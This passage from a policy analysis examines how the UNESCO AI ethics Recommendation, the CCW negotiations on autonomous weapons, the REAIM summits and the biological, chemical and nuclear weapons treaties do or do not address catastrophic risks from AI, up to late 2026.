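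Several provisions are relevant to catastrophic risk but don't name it. The Recommendation asks those involved in AI to prevent and eliminate unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack. Governments and multilateral organisations should take the lead, and should develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". An AI method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and where harm is possible, the people responsible should assess the risk and adopt measures to prevent the harm. Humans should make the final decision when it is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death, and as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

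| Danger | What the Recommendation states | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift and other misuse | States should work with researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses | How much help with a weapon is too much |
| Loss of control | The decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains with humans | That developers must be able to correct or shut down a system |
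| Military escalation | As a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI | That this applies to armed forces |
| Human extinction | One aim is to safeguard the interests of present and future generations | That these interests include survival |
| General-purpose models | A broad description of AI, covering the whole life cycle | That someone should assess the model itself before assessing each use |

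Some of the inferences in the right-hand column are easier to make than others. Hardly anyone would deny that future generations have an interest in existing. It is harder to derive a rule against losing control from the passage on ceding it. The Recommendation treats control as something people hand over deliberately, for efficiency, and can presumably take back. But people can also lose control of a system without deciding to hand it over. A developer who never authorised a system to act alone would comply fully with the passage, even if the system then did so.

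The official who led the drafting later wrote, in a UNESCO publication, that the Recommendation emphasises who should control these technologies and calls on governments to build the institutions and laws to govern them. Who should control them is mainly a question about power among people. A government could bring powerful companies under democratic supervision without solving the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system under anyone's control.

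The rule on life-and-death decisions has a similar limit. It applies to software that decides which patient gets the last ventilator, or a weapon that selects its own targets. When a model only supplies instructions for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, the rule does not fit because a person makes the decision to kill.

The Recommendation sets some firm limits on the use of AI, but it has no comparable rule for models with dangerous capabilities. It rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It says public authorities should prohibit the use of a system if their assessment shows that it would violate the state's human rights obligations. On the environment, it says precaution should prevail where evidence is lacking that an application will work as intended or has adequate safeguards, and that "AI should not be used" where the environmental damage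 is disproportionate.

### What changed between the drafts

UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), written by experts, calls for continuous support for research on the safety and security risks of different approaches to "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". The adopted text still calls on states and companies to support research on safety and security risks, but it no longer mentions long-term AI or catastrophic harms.

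The rapporteur's report does not discuss the change, so it provides no evidence that governments rejected the idea of catastrophic risk. An editor may have found "long-term AI" obscure. The original sentence only called for research and placed no limit on what developers could build. Still, an explicit reference would have given UNESCO's staff a reason to include extreme risks in the assessment tools they later designed.

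The September 2020 draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The adopted text lists "dual use" instead, a milder term for technology with both civilian and military applications. It also adds a restriction to the opening paragraph, which says that the Recommendation addresses ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate".

The negotiators applied this limit at least once. A few countries, Iran most persistently, wanted a reference to protection against "unilateral coercive measures", which usually means sanctions. Most delegations refused because they considered this a matter of international law and security beyond UNESCO's mandate. They also turned down extra references to peace, security and stability, because the text already covered them. A proposal on AI and biological weapons might have met either objection.

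Some revisions strengthened the text. In September 2020 the rule on final human determination covered only life-and-death decisions, and governments later extended it to irreversible ones. They also added the sentence against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI. Irreversibility is central to most accounts of catastrophic risk, so the reference to irreversible decisions is probably the most useful phrase in the Recommendation for anyone applying it to extreme harm.

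### Do the principles already cover extreme harm?

Defenders of the Recommendation can argue that general wording is an advantage. A duty to prevent harm applies to a pandemic as well as to an unfair loan decision, and it still applies when a new kind of model appears. The negotiators avoided long lists partly because lists go out of date, and a 2021 text that named specific dangerous capabilities might already look incomplete.

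Defenders can also argue that present injustice deserves priority. Biased or intrusive systems already affect people who have little power to object, whereas estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. Most UNESCO members have no frontier developer to regulate, but all have schools, courts and welfare offices that may buy AI. Some measures against ordinary harm would also help against extreme harm. For example, the Recommendation calls for protection of whistle-blowers, and an employee of an AI company may be the first person outside its management to learn that a model is dangerous. Negotiators kept the phrase about whistle-blowers although Russia and Iran raised concerns about how it fitted their laws.

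Critics argue that a principle does not manage a catastrophic risk unless it comes with a threshold, a test and a duty to stop. For example, a company's own evaluation might suggest that a new model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Under the Recommendation, the company should assess the risk and adopt measures to preclude the harm. It might add a filter and release the model, while a more cautious company with the same results might cancel the release. Both could claim to have followed the Recommendation, and UNESCO would have no basis for deciding between them.

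The critics are right about this, because a safety rule has to settle the difference between the two companies. A threshold could be useful without being precise. Under the one in California's law, a developer at least knows what kind of event it has to plan for.

The defenders have a better case on priorities. The lack of a threshold does not show that UNESCO was wrong to concentrate on discrimination or access, where it has more expertise and more countries want its help. The problem arises when a government treats its signature on a broad ethical text as proof that it has also dealt with extreme risk. UNESCO could narrow the gap without a new mandate, because its members have already called for testable safety standards. But the Recommendation also tells UNESCO to respect other agencies' mandates and avoid duplicating their work, so UNESCO might leave such standards to ITU or to standards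 organisations outside the UN.

### UNESCO in 2026 and the American withdrawal

In November 2025 UNESCO's members adopted another recommendation on the ethics of technology, this time on neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter brain activity. In *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Goitsemang (2026) found that UNESCO still has significant governance problems despite reforms since 2017, including the lack of a central system for tracking decisions, which weakens accountability. This finding concerns the whole organisation and not its AI work in particular, but UNESCO may have similar trouble following up with 193 governments.

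The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026, so in early October 2026 it is still formally a member. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* reports that the State Department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011, to its "divisive social and cultural causes" and to its focus on the UN's development goals. None of these reasons concerned AI. There is no sign of a reversal. On 30 September 2026 the Chinese news site Huanqiu still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had announced it would leave.

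UNESCO should be able to manage the loss of American money. Euronews (2025) put the American share at about 8 percent of UNESCO's annual budget and expected a smaller effect than at the WHO, which relied more on American funding. Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, regretted the decision but said that UNESCO had prepared for it. UNESCO has also gone without American money before. The United States stopped paying in 2011, left in 2018, and agreed to pay about 619 million dollars in arrears when it returned in 2023.

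The political effect is harder to judge. Euronews reports that the Biden administration rejoined partly to counter China, which had become UNESCO's largest contributor. A second departure could give China more influence over how UNESCO interprets the Recommendation and designs its tools. American companies can still take part on their own, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it and seven other firms agreed to apply the Recommendation's principles.

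The withdrawal makes only a limited difference to catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the United States will have no duty to report to UNESCO on its AI policies. Membership allows UNESCO to ask the United States for such a report, but not to inspect an American developer or delay the release of a model.

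## Autonomous weapons and military AI in the arms-control forums

UNESCO's members agreed that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI, but they did not settle whether this applies to armed forces. Governments have discussed that question since 2014 under the CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

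Many military drones fall outside this definition because a remote operator chooses the target. Some older weapons come close to meeting it without modern AI. The Phalanx, a shipboard gun the US Navy has used since about 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. AI extends this autonomy to more complicated places, where a sensor may mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

### Why the talks went to the CCW

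The CCW, a convention against excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons, is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces fight. That law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Critics of autonomous weapons doubted that a machine could make such judgements, and the CCW was an obvious place to raise that doubt.

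States can also add to the convention without rewriting it. The main text contains general provisions, while separate protocols regulate particular weapons: undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of new rules often cite the 1995 laser protocol, which banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas many want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the link to the operator.

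The Human Rights Council was another possible forum. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, asked governments there to suspend the testing and production of lethal autonomous robots. The Council decides by majority and could have considered police use as well as war. But that November the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on the subject, and most of the diplomacy has stayed in the CCW. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so the states most able to build these weapons take part. Each of them can also block a decision, because the parties decide by consensus.

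### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can send a delegation, so its members are mostly diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments.

In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which the convention's parties endorsed. The group affirmed humanitarian law and human responsibility, and advised states to assess risks during design and testing and to consider whether terrorists might acquire the weapons. It also said that measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The principles imposed no new legal duties. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to obtain a mandate to negotiate one.

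The group's 2023 report went a little further, concluding that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Later that year the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct. In a briefing to General Assembly consultations, the Dutch ambassador called the wording "a carefully crafted formula" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It allowed governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one to work on the same text.

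Ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and revised its draft after each round. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that in September 2025 delegations discussed a revised section of the draft one day and new wording from the ICRC on the weapons' critical functions the next. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A definition that requires all three steps would cover fewer weapons than one that requires only the last two.

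The convention's routine business was in a poor state by then. The parties' 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The meeting's president said he had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate.

The expert group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only just. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated the day before, and on the last afternoon the chair told delegates to "stop the clock" and return at half past seven. The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, but consensus requires only that no state objects, which is weaker support than a vote in favour.

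### What the agreed elements would prohibit

The elements first define which weapons they cover. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not the purpose it was designed for. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition by describing an autonomous drone as mainly a reconnaissance aircraft.

Whether the definition covers a weapon's use also depends on how precisely people choose the target. If a commander picks out one column of vehicles and sends a drone to attack it, the commander has chosen a "specific group of targets", and the chair's explanation suggests that this use is outside the definition. If the commander tells the drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone selects which objects to strike, and the definition covers it.

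The rules combine prohibitions with conditions of use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses the draft of July 2026. The draft's most important prohibition covered autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, listed specific ways to exercise them, and required tests in realistic and varied surroundings. A navy that had tested a weapon only on the open sea would have had trouble justifying its use in a crowded harbour. The draft was more definite than anything in UNESCO's Recommendation because it described a situation in which the user must stop.

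The ICRC considered the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, since it might fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The second was a rule, present in earlier drafts but missing from the July one, limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops but not after they get off, and a weapon may not detect the change.

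Governments weakened the text again in the final week. A few days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. The chair's account in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that the main structure survived: a definition, prohibitions and restrictions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over the weapon's life cycle, and provisions on accountability. The ICRC had described "human judgement and control", but in September the chair and Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgement", which may matter because "human" no longer clearly applies to control.

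The elements are not legally binding. Before the group adopted them, Türkiye stated for the record that they created no obligations and that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflected duties a state already had. It also insisted that the required control need not be constant, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Other governments may see more in the text than Türkiye does, but it mostly organises existing law and explains how to follow it. That could still help a military lawyer decide whether a new weapon is lawful. The ICRC proposed its additions partly to keep the text from merely restating humanitarian law.

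### The Seventh Review Conference

Review conferences take place every five years, so the one in Geneva in November 2026 was a rare opportunity to turn the elements into something stronger. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue, but it did not say whether the next stage should be a negotiation.

Support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 supportive states, including 66 parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António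 Guterres, and the ICRC's president had issued a joint appeal for a treaty in August.

Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting in September that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. It wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, and was willing to renew the expert group as long as it remained a forum for discussion. Austria replied, in effect, that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. Britain and China used more cautious language. Britain wanted a way forward with broad support, and China wanted a mandate acceptable to all.

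The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference did not accept this and instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is supposed to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

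Much of the argument was about the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to it, so the parties agreed on "develop", as the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained. "Negotiate" suggests a treaty, while "develop" could apply to almost any kind of document. Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

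The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Şafak. Sources agree less about which of them did more to prevent a treaty mandate. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to stop stronger restrictions. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss account that mentions American opposition first. Stop Killer Robots complained that observers and campaigners could not attend many of the discussions. Outsiders therefore depend partly on what participants chose to tell them. Counts of treaty supporters also vary, from "more than 95" according to Stop Killer Robots to "over 100" according to LB.ua.

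The result disappointed the treaty's supporters. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch criticised it for not setting out the steps towards new rules. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that the result fell short of Guterres's goal of a completed treaty by the end of 2026. But she called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open (her remarks were reported by Anews).

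Both reactions are reasonable. The earlier mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself, so Russia accepted somewhat more than the discussion forum it had asked for in September. But the governments that object to a treaty can object again in 2028. Even if the recommendation is favourable, a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it, and the last two new protocols each took nearly three years to reach that point. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in about 2031.

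Diplomatic statements are also a poor guide to what armies do. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, while Ukrainian forces use drones that can steer themselves to an operator's chosen target after losing the radio link. The two are compatible, because a protocol might permit such drones. Likewise, Russia's endorsement of human control does not show how much control its soldiers exercise. To find that out, investigators would need military records, the weapons' software or wreckage.

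### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can act by majority, so it has become the main place for treaty supporters to show how many states back a treaty. Its First Committee, where all 193 UN members can vote, handles disarmament and sends its texts to the full Assembly. The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Main request | Votes in favour in the First Committee |
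|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 |

The 2025 figure and the quoted phrase come from Stop Killer Robots (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from the ICRC's statement after the review conference, as quoted by Anews. Support has barely changed in four years, but governments have asked for steadily more. Keeping more than 160 votes for a request for negotiations is a diplomatic success, because it implies that new rules are needed, whereas a request for a report commits governments to little.

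The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 texts but voted against the 2025 one, along with Russia and a few others. The size of the majority is therefore weak evidence of whether the states with the most advanced weapons would accept a treaty.

The Assembly's votes also overstate how many governments will press for a treaty when doing so is difficult. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations in the First Committee, but about 95 to 100 spoke up for a treaty in Geneva the next month. This is partly because more than 60 UN members have not joined the CCW. It is also easier to vote for a non-binding resolution than to confront the United States or Russia in a meeting that needs their consent.

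### Military AI beyond weapons

Most military uses of AI do not involve a weapon that chooses its own target. Armed forces use it to read satellite images, plan supplies, predict an enemy's movements and suggest options to commanders. The CCW's expert group does not deal with these uses, so governments have started a separate track for them.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number backed a fuller "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States were not among them. The summits have no treaty, budget or permanent staff, and none of their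 texts is binding.

The same two governments took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A follow-up in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. This track covers much more than the CCW, including early-warning and decision-support systems, but it has produced nothing as specific as the CCW's rule against weapons with unpredictable effects.

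The trend at the summits is worrying because the commitments in these texts were so modest. If great powers avoid treaties but sign voluntary principles, their officers can at least have a common vocabulary for an emergency. By 2026, Washington and Beijing would not sign even the voluntary principles. They may still follow similar rules at home or discuss them privately, so their refusal to sign does not show that their armed forces are careless.

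### What majority voting would gain and lose

Treaty supporters could stop waiting for consensus and either ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots suggested before the review conference, or gather willing governments outside the UN. The best-known example of the second approach is the ban on antipersonnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to write one. They adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997 and began signing it in Ottawa that December, fourteen months after the invitation.

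The main gain would be a stronger text. A majority could restore the rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and add the ICRC's proposed ban on those that target people. The text could also cover police forces and border guards, which the CCW does not easily cover because it deals with armed conflict. More than 60 UN members outside the CCW would have a vote, and no single government could block an agreement with a last-minute objection.

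The obvious drawback of negotiating outside the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China and India would probably stay out of a treaty they had opposed from the beginning. None of them joined the mine ban. Russia has said that moving the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. If it responded by no longer cooperating in the CCW, supporters could end up with a good treaty among states that own few of the weapons, but no serious talks with the states that own most of them.

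A treaty can influence states that reject it, but the stigma against antipersonnel mines held up better in peacetime than near a large war. The United States never joined the mine ban, yet it almost entirely stopped using these mines after 1991. In 2024, however, it sent some to Ukraine, and in 2025 five parties to the treaty that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave it.

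Stigma would be harder to create for autonomous weapons than for mines. A mine is a recognisable object that a journalist can find and use as evidence. Autonomy depends largely on software, which an army can change overnight, and the same drone may strike with or without a person's approval. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack. A treaty without the main military powers would need a way to find this out, and those powers would be the least likely to open their systems for inspection.

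Consensus also has drawbacks, which its defenders tend to understate. The September 2026 text satisfied Russia and the United States partly because delegations had removed, or at least not insisted on, provisions that either country disliked. Universal support for a rule means little if the rule changes nobody's plans. The best use of a majority may be as a credible threat to proceed without consensus. The more than 160 votes available in New York give opponents some reason to let the Geneva talks move forward. That may have helped produce the two-year mandate, although the public accounts do not establish it.

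### Which catastrophic risks the CCW leaves out

Campaigners sometimes describe autonomous weapons in the language of catastrophic risk. Before the conference, a Human Rights Watch official spoke of the weapons' "existential dangers". The three organisations listed more familiar harms, such as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability. These are serious, and the CCW is a suitable place to address them, but a treaty that prevented them all would leave most catastrophic risk from AI unaddressed.

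The closest connection to catastrophic risk is mass killing with small drones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that cheap antipersonnel weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch very large numbers of them without an operator for each. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would apply directly to this danger, but governments have left that provision out. The ICRC also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

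The CCW does not cover general-purpose models unless someone connects them to a weapon. A frontier model that helps a novice make a pathogen does not select and engage targets, and the convention covers only conventional weapons. If an army builds the same model into a drone, the elements apply to the drone. The army would then need to show that the system identifies targets predictably, which could be difficult with a model that a company trained for many other purposes. In principle, this gives a military buyer a reason to demand information from the developer. However, Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the text requires anyone to share source code or training data, or limits legitimate research and industry.

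Civilian developers therefore set many of the limits themselves. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. No CCW rule prevented the change, because the convention binds states, not companies. A government that joined a protocol might have to control its arms manufacturers, but a company that sells access to a general-purpose model it trained would have few obligations until a customer turned the model into a weapon.

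The elements also omit systems that recommend targets for people to approve. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants and had sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army disputed the account. If the report is accurate, people made the final decision, so Lavender was probably not an autonomous weapon in the CCW's sense. General humanitarian law still applied to every attack, but the elements' specific rules on testing and predictability would not apply, even where the human check was superficial.

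More fundamentally, most escalation risk is outside the CCW because humanitarian law regulates how armed forces fight, whereas escalation concerns whether a war begins or grows. If two rival navies patrolled a strait with autonomous boats, one boat could misread a manoeuvre as an attack and sink a warship. If it hit a military target, harmed no civilians and performed as its tests predicted, it might satisfy every rule in the elements about the effects of an attack, but it might still start a war. Rules on predictability could make such an accident somewhat less likely, but they do not require rival governments to warn each other, keep their systems apart or stop firing while they check what happened.

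The danger would be greater with AI in nuclear command, which the CCW does not cover. The UN's newest AI institutions, the Panel and the Dialogue, do not cover it either, because they deal only with non-military AI. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) shows how separate the discussions have become. It lists seven international platforms for AI governance and finds few connections among them. The CCW's expert group is not on the list, but appears in the introduction, next to cyber security.

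In the CCW talks, "control" concerns whether a commander can foresee and limit what a weapon will do in an attack. Loss of control in the wider sense could involve a system in a company's data centre with no weapon attached. Some of the same methods could help with both, such as realistic testing and reliable ways to interrupt a system, but a government that kept every weapon under human control would still need other rules for systems in data centres.

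## AI and the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent falls under treaties other than the CCW. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each ban a whole class of weapons, while the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. These treaties deal with mass killing, so they address the catastrophic risks of AI more directly than most international law does. But the negotiators had laboratories, factories and stockpiles in mind rather than software.

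### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that grows far more than vaccine tests need is breaking the treaty.

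The ban applies whatever an agent's origin or method of production, so it covers a pathogen designed with AI just as it covers a natural one, without an amendment to the treaty.

Article I is much harder to apply to the model itself. The model is not an agent or a toxin. Article I also bans equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, but a model that people use mostly for homework and programming hardly meets that description.

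A user's purpose is also hard to judge from a conversation. Fakti.bg's *The New Danger* describes a September report in which the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked many attempts by researchers to use AI for work that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the same research could serve medicine. An inspector can compare the size of a fermenter with the amount of vaccine a laboratory claims to make, but an AI company often has only the user's questions.

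### No inspectors for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and no organisation to check whether they comply. A small support unit in Geneva arranges meetings and collects the parties' yearly declarations about their laboratories. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a binding protocol that would have included inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

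The convention has still been of some use. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people had feared. But that record mostly concerns governments. Few private groups have ever had the skill to make such weapons, and AI might lower that barrier.

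In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. It decides by consensus, and its seven subjects include verification and developments in science and technology. AI has come up mainly under science. At the opening of the August 2026 session, the Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, mentioned reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that "a gap may emerge between these rapidly advancing capabilities" and states' ability to understand how to govern them and prevent their misuse. He was giving his own view. The group has adopted only procedural reports so far, so it has no agreed position on AI.

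The most promising idea for AI in the draft is a permanent body of scientific advisers. According to CBW Events, this body could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. AI would be an obvious choice. IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, held a trial run on AI in Trieste in February 2024. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, advised states to continuously review trends in AI.

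Some delegations want the advisers to report every year, while others would have them report only at the review conference, which meets every five years. The choice may matter more for AI than for most of biology, because a report every five years would describe AI models that companies had long since withdrawn.

The group also has only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft by the end of August. But no state has to stand by its agreement to a paragraph unless the group adopts the whole report. Iran and Russia have objected in several recent sessions, and in August the United States resisted language on outside funding that every other speaker supported. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided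 over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

An agreement in December would give the BWC a way to study AI, but it would not create inspectors. On verification, the draft covers only what states might discuss in future. Meyer pointed out that parts of the decisions might have to wait until the 2032 review conference if the 2027 conference does not put them into effect at once.

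### The chemical inspectorate

The CWC also has a general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its user intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine which plants governments must declare and inspectors may visit, but a chemical missing from the lists can still be a weapon. A new nerve agent designed with AI would therefore be illegal immediately, even though inspectors might not look for it on routine visits.

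Unlike the BWC, the CWC has an organisation to verify compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. They also inspect civilian chemical plants, and since 2018 some OPCW staff have worked to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. The parties were able to assign that task over Russia's objection because the CWC lets them decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails.

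The OPCW began serious work on AI in 2024. It met experts from IBM and Google DeepMind that April, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group on existential risks from AI, and in October it held a global conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat. In January 2025, on the recommendation of its scientific advisers, it started a temporary working group of 15 experts to consider the risks and signs of misuse, and how AI could help the OPCW. Slides from the OPCW (2026) list four subgroups, on the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals, on protecting and curating data, on combining data, and on simulation and training. The last two seem meant more to improve inspections than to restrain AI.

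The group published its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. The report is scientific advice, so it does not bind governments or companies. At a meeting in Shanghai, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias spoke of the need to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, including by non-state actors, according to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*.

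In theory, OPCW inspectors could enter an AI company's offices. Any party to the CWC can request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse it. But the request has to concern a possible breach of the treaty, such as a state's secret weapons programme, so concern about a model's chemistry capabilities would not be sufficient grounds. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so one at an AI company seems unlikely.

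### Private persons and resolution 1540

The weapons treaties mainly address states. After investigators exposed a private network that sold nuclear technology, led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the Security Council tried to address non-state actors too. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the treaties.

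Under the resolution, states must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against assisting or financing anyone who tries. They must secure dangerous materials and control exports of related materials. The resolution defines "related materials" to include equipment and technology that appear in the relevant treaties or on national control lists.

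Because the resolution's definition of related materials includes "technology", a state that puts a model's weights on its control list could reasonably treat them as covered, with the duties that follow. The resolution does not require any state to list model weights. The United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export controls in January 2025, but announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

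A committee of the Council follows up on the resolution by collecting reports and connecting states that need help with states that offer it. The committee has no inspectors and imposes no penalties. The resolution also omits radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it covers only some of the weapons at issue in CBRN uplift. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers individuals who use radiological weapons, but it binds only the states that have joined it.

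### Nuclear command and the votes in New York

The main obstacle for a private person trying to build a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. AI may help with the physics, but it cannot supply these materials, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of them in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Diplomats have therefore paid more attention to the AI that nuclear-armed states might install in their command, control and communications systems, which detect an attack, inform leaders and carry the order to launch.

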